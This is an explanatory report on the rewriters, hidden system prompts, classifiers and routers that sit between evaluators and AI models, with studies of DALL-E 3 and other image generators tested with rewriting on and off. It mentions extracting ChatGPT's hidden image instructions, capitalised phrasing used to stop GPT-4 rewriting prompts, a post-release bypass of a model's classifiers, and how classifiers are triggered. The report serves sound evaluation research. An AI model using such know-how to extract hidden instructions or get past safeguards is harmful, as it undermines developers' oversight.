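# Requiring AI developers to give evaluators access to models without prompt revision

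## What stands between an evaluator's prompt and the model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into text, code or images. Few people outside the company that trained the model use it directly. They use an app, or they send prompts from their own software through an application programming interface (API). In both cases the company runs software between the user and the model that may rewrite the prompt, add to it, block it or send it to a different model. Each piece of this software is a provider layer, and the trained model without these layers is the underlying model.

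External evaluators test models they did not build. Some work for government institutes, others for nonprofits or companies, and much of their work concerns dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If an evaluator tests through the ordinary product, the result reflects both the model and its provider layers, and outsiders often cannot separate their effects. The proposal to require unrevised access is meant to solve this problem. Unrevised access means that the evaluator's prompt reaches a known model exactly as written, and that the developer either switches the provider layers off or discloses them in full. The name refers to prompt revision, the automatic rewriting of a user's prompt, usually by a language model, before it reaches the model that produces the output. Prompt revision is only one of the provider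 layers, and often not the most important one in a test for dangerous capabilities.

### One prompt, step by step

The layers and their order vary by product, but a prompt to a current product may well pass through all of the following.

Prompt revision is easiest to see in image generators. In OpenAI's image tool, a language model handles the conversation and automatically revises the prompt for a separate model that draws the image. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt specifies that the otter wears the scarf, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming. OpenAI returns the revised prompt with the image. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, its DALL-E 3 customers also received the revised prompt, but could not turn revision off. Google's Imagen models had a rewriter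 that was on by default. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, customers could disable it, but the API returned the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. An evaluator who left the rewriter on and wrote a longer prompt would have had no record of what the image model received.

Text products also do this. ChatGPT's deep research feature searches the web and writes a long report. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, an intermediate model such as GPT-4.1 first asks the user clarifying questions, then writes a more detailed prompt, which is all the research model receives. The API skips both steps and passes on the customer's prompt unchanged, so evaluators who test deep research through the API are testing something different from those who test it in ChatGPT.

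The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider puts before the conversation, and the model reads it together with the user's words. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, starts every conversation in its apps with a system prompt that provides current information, such as product details, and encourages certain behaviour. For its current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* pages contain only the version used for some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which are not on those pages.

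Prompts sent through an API may also reach the model with text added. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right one, which a model cannot know from its training. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so something other than his instructions was still supplying it. If a test simulates events in another month, the real date is a clue that the events are staged. A later complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, includes what the poster presents as a longer hidden message, with default rules on formatting, length and tone. This is a user's claim, not a statement from OpenAI.

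A classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or outputs, may then read the input before the main model produces anything. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The block is visible through the API. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer receives an ordinary response with a refusal marker and usually a category, such as cyber, biology or the development of competing AI models. The company warns that benign work can trigger any of these categories. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access after suspicious cybersecurity traffic, and the API then returns an error code.

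One of Anthropic's categories is awkward for evaluators in particular because it covers prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning, for instance in a scratchpad before the answer. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists this as an ordinary technique of capability testing. A standard test prompt can therefore set off a safety classifier even when its topic is harmless.

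Many products use software called a router to send a flagged prompt to a different model. Anthropic's Claude apps do this by default, but users can turn it off, in which case the conversation pauses instead. API customers have to opt in to the switch, and the reply names the model that answered. For about an hour after a switch, the API may send later turns in the same conversation straight to the substitute. Those replies carry no marker for the handoff, since the first model never ran, so an evaluator has to check the model name on each one. OpenAI could also send requests in its coding agent, Codex, to the older GPT-5.2 if they looked like risky security work, according to its *Cyber Safety*. ChatGPT has sent emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more conservative model, and paying subscribers accused the company of doing so secretly, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI responds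 to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

Once the prompt reaches the model, the model's own restrictions apply. For its recent models, OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection of abuse after the fact. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so no one can switch them off for a test the way they can switch off a classifier.

A provider can also weaken an answer without blocking it, and this is the hardest change to notice. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the accompanying safety document that it used "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about frontier AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that users could receive a deliberately weakened answer with no sign of it, whereas the model's cyber and biology restrictions showed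 a notification. Researchers protested, and within a day Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Evaluators test for the ability to do AI research, among other things, and anyone who ran such a test that day without having read the 319-page document could have recorded the weakened answers as the model's best.

Finally, an output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. If an API customer has fallback turned on and receives the answer as a stream, word by word, the second model continues from the text the first had already produced, and a marker shows where the second model's text begins. If the customer instead waits for the complete answer, Anthropic discards the partial text and the second model starts afresh.

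### What "base model behaviour" can mean

People who ask for access behind these layers often say they want to see how the "base model" behaves. The phrase has at least three meanings, and a developer who misunderstands which one they intend may give them access that is of little use.

In the strict sense, a base model is one that has only been through pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. It has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. If asked a question, it may continue with five more questions, since a document could plausibly go on that way. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that benchmark results from an early-stage model may not be informative until it has been fine-tuned, or trained further to shape it for use.

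A helpful-only model goes through post-training without the part that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI describes it as a model produced through post-training that answers any request, even a harmful one. Developers make it deliberately, with extra work, and the public does not normally get access to it.

The third meaning is the underlying model, with the same weights that serve the public but no rewriter, hidden system prompt, classifier or router between it and the evaluator. It still refuses whatever it was trained to refuse.

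Demands for unrevised access usually concern the underlying model and the helpful-only model. To test for dangerous capabilities, an evaluator tends to need a helpful-only model with the classifiers off. The underlying model may still decline to write an exploit when the classifiers are off, and an active classifier would stop the request from reaching a helpful-only model. However, a helpful-only model's weights differ somewhat from those of the model on sale, so a result carries over only if the two versions have much the same knowledge and abilities. That seems a fair assumption when refusal training is the only difference, but the evaluator has to take the developer's word that it is.

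### Three questions and what to test for each

Which version to test depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what a model is capable of when someone tries properly, what it tends to do when left to itself, or what the finished product lets through. CSIS, a Washington think tank, separates the first two in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*: a model that obediently helps a malicious user can be dangerous without being misaligned, and a model that breaks rules isn't necessarily dangerous.

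A test of what the product lets through should be run on the product itself, with every layer on, including the classifier. The tester plays the attacker, and OpenAI recommends in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that the attack be as strong as the adversary in question could manage.

To test a model's tendencies, an evaluator needs the version the public will use, including its refusal training. A helpful-only model would give misleading results, because willingness to refuse is one of the tendencies under study. The system prompt can also push behaviour either way, so an evaluator would want to read it and test with and without it. OpenAI's playbook does not cover this area and says that more work is needed.

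The ordinary product is the wrong thing to test for capability, because the evaluator wants the best performance the model can give. Efforts to get that performance are called elicitation, and they include better prompts, tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, many attempts at the same task, and sometimes further training. Elicitation matters because a genuine success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure shows only that this attempt did not work, and someone more persistent may succeed later. OpenAI therefore calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure, and advises evaluators to report a score as a lower bound if performance was still rising when they stopped.

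Capability evaluators need not strip away every layer between their prompt and the model. Performance on long tasks depends heavily on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry. With a good harness, a model may finish a job that it never completes with a bare one. For this reason, OpenAI reasonably asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, and objects to testing only through a "stripped-down model interface". Similarly, an image model may draw better from a rewritten prompt than from a terse one. Evaluators need control over the layers so they can keep those that help, remove those that obstruct, and know which ones were running during a test.

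### Missed capabilities and borrowed ones

Without that control, an evaluator can miss a dangerous capability or overestimate what the model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error a false negative and the second a false positive.

Routing shows how a false negative comes about. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of the tasks in a test, the substitute model can solve a smaller share *q*, and the router diverts a share *f* of the prompts. If the diverted tasks are about as hard as the rest, the evaluator will measure

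(1 − *f*)*p* + *f**q*,

which is too low by *f*(*p* − *q*). With *p* at 80%, *q* at 30% and half the prompts diverted, the score comes out at 55%. If the product blocks flagged prompts outright, *q* is zero and the score is 40%. In everyday use the effect is negligible, because *f* is tiny. Anthropic estimated that its covert restriction on Fable 5 would touch roughly 0.03% of traffic. In a test of hacking or virology, *f* could be close to one, because evaluators in those fields write exactly the prompts that the classifiers exist to catch. The error is largest in the tests where it does most harm.

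False positives arise when a tester credits the model with something another component did. If GPT-4.1 turns a vague question into a detailed research plan, and the research model carries the plan out well, a tester in ChatGPT may credit the research model with the planning. Similarly, if a classifier blocks a request, the tester may conclude that the model is cautious when it would have complied without the classifier.

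An evaluator who can see the layers can correct for some of their effects. The evaluator can exclude refusals marked with a category code from the score, and OpenAI wants reports to state how many samples refusals compromised. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who has read the system prompt may be able to tell whether a model failed a dangerous question because it lacked the ability or because the prompt told it not to answer. The model's written reasoning can also help show this, where the developer shares it. None of these methods works on a change the evaluator can't detect.

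A capability that users cannot reach through the product still matters, because safeguards are not permanent. Outsiders sometimes find a way past them after release, as happened with Fable 5. Anthropic says the reported bypass exposed only routine defensive security work, but the company had to train a new classifier to stop it. A thief who copied the weights would not get the classifiers, which run on the company's servers. Customers who are allowed to fine-tune a model can train its refusals away, and the provider can change a layer overnight, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

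The objection also gets the order of decisions wrong. Under the safety frameworks the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers first name the capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, then test for them to decide how much protection a model needs. If the safeguards are on during the test, they lower the score, and the low score becomes a reason to think the model needs few safeguards.

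### How deep the access goes

Evaluators also classify access by how much of the model's internals they can see. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, evaluators with black-box access can send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but can't see the internals. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, and the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access is full access, which includes seeing and changing the model's internal activity as it computes an answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the levels in much the same way, with each level including the one before.

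The two schemes classify helpful-only models differently. Charnock and colleagues count them as black-box access, because the evaluator only sends prompts and reads replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts them in a separate class, "outside-the-box", along with training data, source code and internal documents. So when a developer reports giving testers black-box access, readers cannot tell from the term alone whether the testers had a model that would answer their questions.

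Unrevised access is largely independent of this scale. A developer can turn off its classifiers, disclose the system prompt and provide a helpful-only model without showing the evaluator any of the model's internal values. Charnock and colleagues list the option to disable classifiers under black-box access, and put the system prompt in the lowest of their three levels of information for evaluators. An evaluator could also receive word probabilities from an API that still adds a hidden system prompt, in which case the probabilities would be precise but would reflect a different input from the one the evaluator wrote. Deeper access carries more risk for the developer, because internal values can help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model. But even through a plain text box, a helpful-only model would be useful to an evaluator with bad intentions, or to someone who stole the evaluator's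 password. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers currently decide whether to give access at any depth, and they often give no more than API access.

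## DALL-E 3, whose prompt rewriting could not be switched off

OpenAI released DALL-E 3, an image generator, in October 2023. Every prompt first went through GPT-4, the company's main language model at the time, for rewriting, and customers had no setting to prevent this. That made the model awkward to test. However, a group of academics studying how people learn to write prompts compared people who used DALL-E 3 with the rewriting on against people for whom they had partly suppressed it. Their study was not about AI safety, but it measured how much a layer the provider adds between the user and the model changes a result, and evaluators rarely have such a measurement.

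### From six words to 86

The image model received only GPT-4's version of a prompt, which could be far longer than the original. Microsoft, which sold DALL-E 3 to business customers through its Azure cloud service, gives the example "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The rewritten prompt is 86 words long and adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, the water of Puget Sound and the snow-covered peak of Mount Rainier.

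API customers could read the rewritten prompt in a field of the reply called revised_prompt. Suppose an evaluator wanted to test whether the image model could distinguish Seattle from other waterfront cities. If the Space Needle appeared in the picture, it might be there only because GPT-4 had added its name to the prompt, which would make the result a false positive. The evaluator could see the addition in revised_prompt, but any reworded prompt would go through GPT-4 again.

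Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-4's rewriting varies from one run to the next, so the same six words can lead to many different prompts, and an image generator produces a different picture each time even from the same prompt. An evaluator who requested twenty images was averaging over random variation in GPT-4's rewriting as well as in the image model.

In ChatGPT the rewriting went further. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, asked for a posh pelican with a monocle at the Monaco Grand Prix. He didn't specify a style, but got a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image, each from a different prompt. The instructions behind this had already leaked, and Willison extracted them himself. They required ChatGPT to state the descent and gender of each person in a picture and to replace the names of recent artists with descriptions of their style. They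 also required it to replace references to real people with generic descriptions, "EVEN WHEN the instructions ask for the prompt to not be changed".

### Why OpenAI rewrote prompts

OpenAI had a technical reason for rewriting prompts. Older image generators often ignored words in a prompt. In the DALL-E 3 paper, Ramesh and his co-authors at OpenAI attributed this to poor captions in the training data, so they had a model write long, highly descriptive captions and trained on those instead. The new models followed prompts better. However, according to an OpenAI employee who worked on DALL-E 3, a model trained on very detailed prompts also performs best with them. Most people type only a few words. OpenAI's *About DALL·E 3* says that other systems forced users to learn prompt engineering, the craft of wording prompts well, and the rewriter did much of that work for them.

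OpenAI also rewrote prompts to control what the pictures showed. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document published with the model, explains that the rewriting removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and gave people specific attributes. OpenAI had analysed more than 100,000 requests from an early trial and found about 3,500 images of public figures, including some whom the prompts had not named. The people in the trial's images were also mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to ask for more varied people.

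It also scored several versions of the rewriter on how well they did this. The untuned version scored 60.8 and the tuned one 64.0. Adding a second pass by GPT-4 raised the score to 75.3, and a second pass by a specially trained GPT-3.5 raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the tuned version alone because a second pass would have made the product slower and more complex. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, but they show that customers were getting a compromise, which OpenAI could revise whenever the trade-off changed.

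OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change the meaning of a prompt, and that early versions had sometimes added people to a scene or given human characteristics to non-human things. It also disclosed that the outside testers who looked for risks before launch had used both the API and ChatGPT, which sometimes had different safeguards, so their results could differ. The examples in the system card come from ChatGPT, so they show how the whole product behaves.

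### The workaround

The only way to limit the rewriting was to ask GPT-4 not to do it. OpenAI's documentation, which a developer quotes in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, said that customers could not currently disable the feature. It suggested starting the prompt with a statement that they needed to test the tool with extremely simple prompts, followed by "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". An earlier version of Microsoft's help page *What is prompt transformation?* gave the same wording but warned that the system might still alter specific details. The current version omits the workaround.

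Users reported mixed success with OpenAI's recommended wording in another thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*. The developer who started the thread had asked for an acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees and added "Do not revise my prompt", which had no effect. OpenAI's wording then worked for him, but another user tried a similar instruction and still got a rewritten prompt. A third user had asked for OpenAI's logo on a green background. GPT-4 rewrote the prompt to describe an emblem of openness and artificial intelligence, and the image model drew a green coin with a dollar sign. Anyone who saw only that picture might have concluded that DALL-E 3 was bad at following instructions.

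### Copying a picture with and without the rewriter

The figures for this case come from a comparison that Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 1,893 for the analysis. Each person was given one of 15 target images, such as a photograph of a blonde woman in a surgical mask holding a shopping basket, and had to reproduce it as closely as possible by writing prompts. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned another $8.

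The researchers randomly assigned participants to the older DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its normal rewriting, or DALL-E 3 (Verbatim). For the verbatim group, they silently added a version of OpenAI's recommended instruction before each prompt. Participants did not know which model they were using or that the system might rewrite their prompts. The models processed each prompt with no memory of earlier ones.

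To score the results, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a long list of numbers, in such a way that images with similar content get similar lists. If **a** is the list for the target and **b** the list for a participant's image, their cosine similarity is

(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Because the same prompt gives a different image each time, the researchers generated ten images for every prompt and averaged the scores.

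Participants with the verbatim version of DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those with DALL-E 2, while participants with normal rewriting scored only 0.0069 higher. The share of the new model's advantage that disappeared was therefore

(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 = 0.0095 / 0.0164 ≈ 58%.

The participants in the rewriting group don't seem to have tried less hard. Their prompts were about as long as the verbatim group's, and both groups wrote longer prompts than the people using DALL-E 2. But the rewriting group benefited less from the effort. Jahani and colleagues often found that the rewritten prompts had added details or changed phrasing that did not fit the target. This is unsurprising, because GPT-4 never received the target image and could only guess at details the participant left out, such as the colour of the shopping basket.

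An evaluator who didn't know about the rewriting could easily have missed the improvement. In the simpler statistical tests that the team registered before the experiment, DALL-E 3 with rewriting did not significantly beat DALL-E 2 on participants' first attempts or on the average of their attempts. It did beat DALL-E 2 on their best attempts, which fits the usual advice to judge a capability by the best of many tries. The verbatim version beat DALL-E 2 on all three measures.

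Jahani and colleagues give the 58% a 95% interval of 40 to 76%, but they don't explain how they calculated it, and it seems too narrow. Their two comparisons with DALL-E 2 imply standard errors of about 0.003 each. Treating the three groups as independent gives an interval of very roughly 20 to 95%. The rewriting almost certainly reduced the gain on this task, but the data are too imprecise to tell whether it removed a quarter of the gain or nearly all of it.

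The gain was also small to begin with, at 0.0164, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The choice of target image mattered far more, with average similarity ranging from 0.669 on the hardest image to 0.892 on the easiest.

### How much came from the model and how much from the prompts

The verbatim group had a better model than the DALL-E 2 group, but they had also learned to write for it, with prompts that were 24% longer on average. To separate these effects, Jahani and colleagues took the prompts people had written for one model and ran them on the other, which they call a replay. Let *S*(*p*, *m*) be the average similarity when prompts written by users of model *p* run on model *m*, where 2 stands for DALL-E 2 and 3 for the verbatim version of DALL-E 3. The total gain then splits into two parts:

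*S*(3, 3) − *S*(2, 2) = [*S*(2, 3) − *S*(2, 2)] + [*S*(3, 3) − *S*(2, 3)].

The first bracket is the model effect, or what people would have gained by keeping their old prompts. It was 0.0084, about 51% of the total. The second is the prompting effect, or the extra gain from prompts written with the new model in mind. It was 0.0079, about 48% of the total. The shares don't add up to 100% because the researchers estimated each effect in a separate regression. When they ran the DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2, they found no significant benefit, so the longer prompts helped only on a model that could use them.

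The researchers ran the replays in March and June 2024, months after the experiment. They also regenerated the original combinations, in case OpenAI had changed the models since. OpenAI had changed its content filters, so 371 of 18,990 prompts that had worked in December now produced fewer images than requested, or none.

The evidence supports only a rough split of about half each. The split was 54% to 45% with DreamSim, a similarity measure designed to match human perception more closely, and 43% to 56% when the researchers rescaled the CLIP scores to account for some targets being harder than others.

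Testing a new model with prompts written for an old one would have found only half of the improvement on this task, even without a rewriter. The rewriter seems to have cancelled out about as much as people had gained by adapting their prompts. DALL-E 2 users' prompts gained 0.0084 when replayed without adaptation on the verbatim version of DALL-E 3, while people who had practised on DALL-E 3 with the rewriter on gained 0.0069. That difference is well within the margin of error, but the practice clearly helped them very little.

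The paper also has a formal theory of why people adapt, and it doesn't hold up well. It sets the quality of an image at

*Q* = 1 − *e*^(−*θsx*),

where *θ* is the capacity of the model, *s* the user's skill and *x* the effort put into prompts. If each unit of effort costs *k*, the user does best to choose *x* = ln(*θs*/*k*) / (*θs*). Jahani and colleagues say that this effort rises as the model improves. But they also assume that *k* is close to zero, and in that case it falls. With *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.01, for example, doubling *θ* from 0.5 to 1 cuts the best effort from about 7.8 to 4.6. In the formula, a better model lets people get away with less work, whereas the actual participants wrote more. Fortunately the replay results don't depend on the theory, because they come from subtracting measured scores.

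### Designing a logo

In the summer of 2025 the same team ran a second experiment, in which the harm from rewriting disappeared. The three groups and the rules were the same as before, but participants designed a logo from a short brief and had no correct image to copy. One brief asked for a logo for a family-owned brewery in Vermont, with a pine tree, hops and barley. The team analysed data from 1,857 people.

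Without a target, the researchers needed another way to measure quality. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, look at pairs of logos and choose the one that better met the brief, nearly 21 million times in all. From the results they estimated a strength *β* for each logo with the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. The probability that logo *i* beats logo *j* is

*e*^(*βᵢ*) / (*e*^(*βᵢ*) + *e*^(*βⱼ*)).

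The verbatim version of DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by 0.8075 on this scale, and the version with rewriting beat it by 0.8337. A gap of 0.81 means that the stronger logo wins about 69% of the time. The two versions of DALL-E 3 differ by 0.026, which means that the stronger logo wins at most 51% of the time. Rewriting raised the gain over DALL-E 2 by 3.2%, with a 95% interval from −5.6% to 12.1%. Jahani and colleagues call this a modest improvement, but the interval includes zero, so the safer reading is that they found no effect.

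The replay also gave very different results, with the model accounting for about 93% of the gain and the prompts for 7%. The prompting effect was not statistically significant. Prompts for DALL-E 3 were again about 25% longer than those for DALL-E 2, but the extra words made little difference to the quality of the logo.

The likely explanation is that the logo task had no target image to match. If GPT-4 added a sunset to a brewery logo, the result might be better or worse, but it would not be incorrect. In the copying task, every detail GPT-4 invented risked making the image less like the one the participant was looking at.

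Another result from the first experiment supports this. The researchers showed the target images to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, and asked it to write prompts to reproduce them. On the easiest target, its prompts averaged a similarity of 0.944, against 0.892 for the participants' prompts. So a language model can write very good prompts for DALL-E 3 when it has the information it needs. The default rewriter had only the user's words, and its instructions from OpenAI also served other purposes.

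The logo scores were not well validated. The team tried to check them against human judgments of about 19,000 pairs, but the judges disagreed too much for their ratings to be a useful standard, and on some briefs they agreed no more often than chance. The scores therefore depend on one small OpenAI model judging images that another OpenAI model, GPT-4, helped to specify. The judging model may simply give higher scores to the kind of elaborate picture that GPT-4 tends to describe.

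### How verbatim the verbatim group was

Jahani and colleagues never had unrevised access. Despite the hidden instruction, GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts in the verbatim group. The researchers compared what participants had written with the prompts that reached the image model, using a text-matching score where 100 means identical. The average was 77 in the verbatim group and 44 in the group with normal rewriting. They could work this out only because the API returned the revised prompts, and they might otherwise have believed that their instruction had worked.

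They compare their design to an intent-to-treat analysis in medicine, which compares patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it, and usually understates the treatment's effect. Since rewriting seems to hurt performance in the copying task, it presumably hurt the verbatim group somewhat too, so DALL-E 3's true advantage over DALL-E 2 was probably larger than 0.0164. The same caveat applies to the logos, where both groups had some rewriting and so would look more alike than they should.

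Asking GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone works only if its other instructions allow it, and this workaround would have been weakest in the safety tests that needed it most. For example, an evaluator might have wanted to know whether DALL-E 3 could produce a convincing fake photograph of a politician. But one stated purpose of the rewriting was to remove the names of public figures, and the leaked ChatGPT instructions required this even if the user objected.

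The experiments are limited evidence. They cover a single pair of models from one company, and they test the ability to copy a stock photo, a narrow capability that has little to do with the ones that worry governments. The 58% figure can't be used to correct results for another product. The group with normal rewriting was a secondary part of the design, and the researchers do not base their main conclusions on comparing it with the verbatim group. Microsoft funded the work and employs one of the authors, and another is a visiting researcher at OpenAI, although neither company had an obvious interest in finding that the rewriter made the product worse at this task.

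OpenAI's case for rewriting is still reasonably good. Most people who type six words probably want a nice picture, and a model trained on long captions needs more than six words to produce one. Some of the safety reasons are good too, since a switch open to every customer would have let anyone put the public figures' names back in. These reasons support having the rewriter on by default, and perhaps restricting who may turn it off, but they don't explain why a researcher with a legitimate reason to test the image model should have had to ask GPT-4 in capital letters to leave the prompt alone. The OpenAI employee on the forum accepted that people wanted more control and promised to tell his team. Azure customers never got that control for DALL-E 3, and Microsoft retired the model on 4 March 2026, so nobody can repeat the experiment there with the rewriting fully off. Some newer generators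 do have a switch.

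## Image and video generators tested with rewriting on and off

In the copying task, the rewriter made DALL-E 3 look worse than it was. Rewriting can also make a system look better, and by a much larger margin. *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 image and video systems on simple written questions to find out whether a model can reason about text that it sees only as part of a picture. For three of the systems, turning rewriting on raised the score from zero to more than 80%. The study wasn't about safety, but unlike DALL-E 3's testers, the researchers could turn rewriting off.

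### A question card with an empty box

Each test item is a picture of a card with a title, a printed question and an empty box labelled "Write the answer here:". The system must return the same picture with the correct answer in the box. Every card comes with the same text prompt, which contains nothing about the question: "Complete the task shown on the card. Keep everything else on the card unchanged."

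There are six types of task, which differ in how much of the answer is already visible on the card:

- Copy: reproduce a random string of characters.
- Instruction: apply a rule to a word, such as writing it backwards.
- Context: pick a word out of a short passage.
- Visual: answer a question about a scene of coloured shapes.
- Arithmetic: work out a short expression.
- Factual: supply a fact, such as a capital city or a chemical symbol.

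The full set has 1,995 test items. To mark them, Chu and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.8-Max, transcribe whatever was in the box without access to the question or the correct answer. An item counted as correct only if the transcription matched the correct answer exactly. Video generators received the card as their first frame, and their main score depends on the last frame.

### One setting, off and on

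Three of the systems run on Alibaba's cloud service, which has a setting called prompt_extend. Alibaba Cloud's *Text-to-image prompt guide* (2025) explains that this feature uses a large language model to rewrite prompts. Chu and colleagues ran the same items with the setting off and then on, keeping the model, card, text prompt and random seed (the number that fixes the generator's random choices) the same. Repeated runs of the same request gave almost identical pictures, so chance variation can't explain the difference between the two settings.

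| System | Rewriting off | Rewriting on | 95% interval with rewriting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro (image editing) | 0% | 91.7% | 82–96% |
| Wan2.6-Image (image editing) | 0% | 81.7% | 70–89% |
| Wan 3.0 (video) | 0% | 83.3% | 72–91% |

With rewriting off, the two image editors left the box empty on every item. Wan 3.0 left it empty or scribbled something like "17". Its fixed instruction, to write only the answer in the box, was slightly different from the editors', so its score isn't strictly comparable with theirs.

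The intervals in the table are not from the paper, which doesn't give the number of items in this comparison. It was probably 60, ten for each task. Every score for a single task is a multiple of 10%, and the three totals match 55, 49 and 50 correct answers out of 60. If *p* is the share correct and *n* the number of items, the Wilson method puts the limits of the interval at

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

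with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. When *p* is zero, the upper limit is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or 6%. So the true score with rewriting off could be a few per cent, but no more.

Sixty items are enough to show that the setting matters. For Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, 55 items went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. If the setting had no effect, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and the chance of all 55 being improvements would be about 1 in 36 quadrillion. The sample is too small to compare the three systems with each other, since their intervals overlap, and the scores for single tasks are very imprecise. For example, Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro got 60% on Copy with rewriting on, or six of ten items, with an interval of 31 to 83%.

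Rewriting hurt DALL-E 3 but helped a lot here, probably mainly because the rewriter in these editing systems reads the card as well as the text prompt, whereas GPT-4 couldn't see the target picture. A language model that can read "What is the capital of Spain?" can easily put "Madrid" in the rewritten prompt.

### Deleting only the answer

A generator may score higher with rewriting on because the rewriter solved the problem, or because it only explained the task better, for instance by saying that the box needed filling in, and left the generator to find the answer. To find out which, Chu and colleagues tested eight models whose rewritten prompts they could edit. They had Qwen3.8-Max remove every trace of the answer from the rewritten prompts, including versions spelled out letter by letter, and keep the rest.

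With the answer deleted, all eight models scored 0%. With the answer left in, the video model MiniMax-H3 had scored 98.3%, and the image editors Qwen-Image-2.1, FLUX.3-klein and FLUX.2-klein had scored 86.0%, 83.4% and 55.5%. The other four had scored 24% or less, so their drop to zero is less informative. The results after deletion cover the arithmetic and factual questions, whose answers can't be read off the card. Qwen-Image-2.1 had scored at least 90% on both kinds before the deletion.

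The models scored zero after the deletion. If the rewriter had only been explaining the task, most of that explanation would have remained and the models should have kept some of their score. For these questions, then, the rewriter was supplying the answer and the generator was drawing it. Crediting the generator with the arithmetic is a false positive, in the sense used earlier.

One weakness of the test is that a generator might reasonably leave the box blank when the prompt doesn't specify the text, even if it could have worked out what belonged there. Further evidence comes from SenseNova, a text-and-image model that can reason in text before it draws. Chu and colleagues tested it with this reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, it still copied 87% of the random strings correctly, so it could evidently follow an instruction to fill in the box, but it got only 2% of the arithmetic and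 none of the factual questions right. With reasoning on, it got 96% of 300 items right. Its written reasoning contained the correct answer for 290 items, and the picture was right for 287 of those. The picture was right for only one of the other ten.

The researchers also tried to train the ability into four of the image editors, using cards with the correct answer already filled in. After this training, the editors copied 80 to 93% of new strings, but they never answered more than 2% of arithmetic and factual questions correctly, even on cards they had trained on. The training run was small and a bigger one might do better, but the researchers went further than most evaluators do to elicit a capability.

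These models still contain some knowledge of the answers. Each image editor has its own language model, the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers for the part that draws. When Chu and colleagues used the encoders of the same four editors as chatbots, the encoders answered 83 to 100% of the arithmetic questions. The researchers also decoded the numbers that Qwen-Image-2.1's encoder passes on. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the start of the correct answer was among the ten most likely continuations, yet the drawing part wrote none of the 150 answers. A score of 0% therefore measures what gets into the picture without a rewriter, but is a poor measure of what is stored in the weights.

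When a model's official rewriter was unreleased or depended on a hosted model, the researchers ran the rewriting instructions on Qwen3.8-Max. For these models, the scores with rewriting on partly measure how well Qwen3.8-Max answers questions, and customers with a weaker rewriter would presumably get worse results.

The limitation may not last either. In the same paper, Chu and colleagues trained small models from scratch that take in and produce only pixels, with no language model. One solved 78.6% of simple word problems when it could write out its steps over several frames. If a commercial generator acquired the same ability, an evaluator who could test it only with the rewriter on probably wouldn't notice, because the score was already close to 100%.

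### Three systems without an unrevised score

Among the image editors, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored highest, at 98.0%, followed by Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image at 94.1% and Nano-Banana-2.1 at 92.0%. Chu and colleagues give no results without rewriting for these three systems, explaining that they could not disable the language step.

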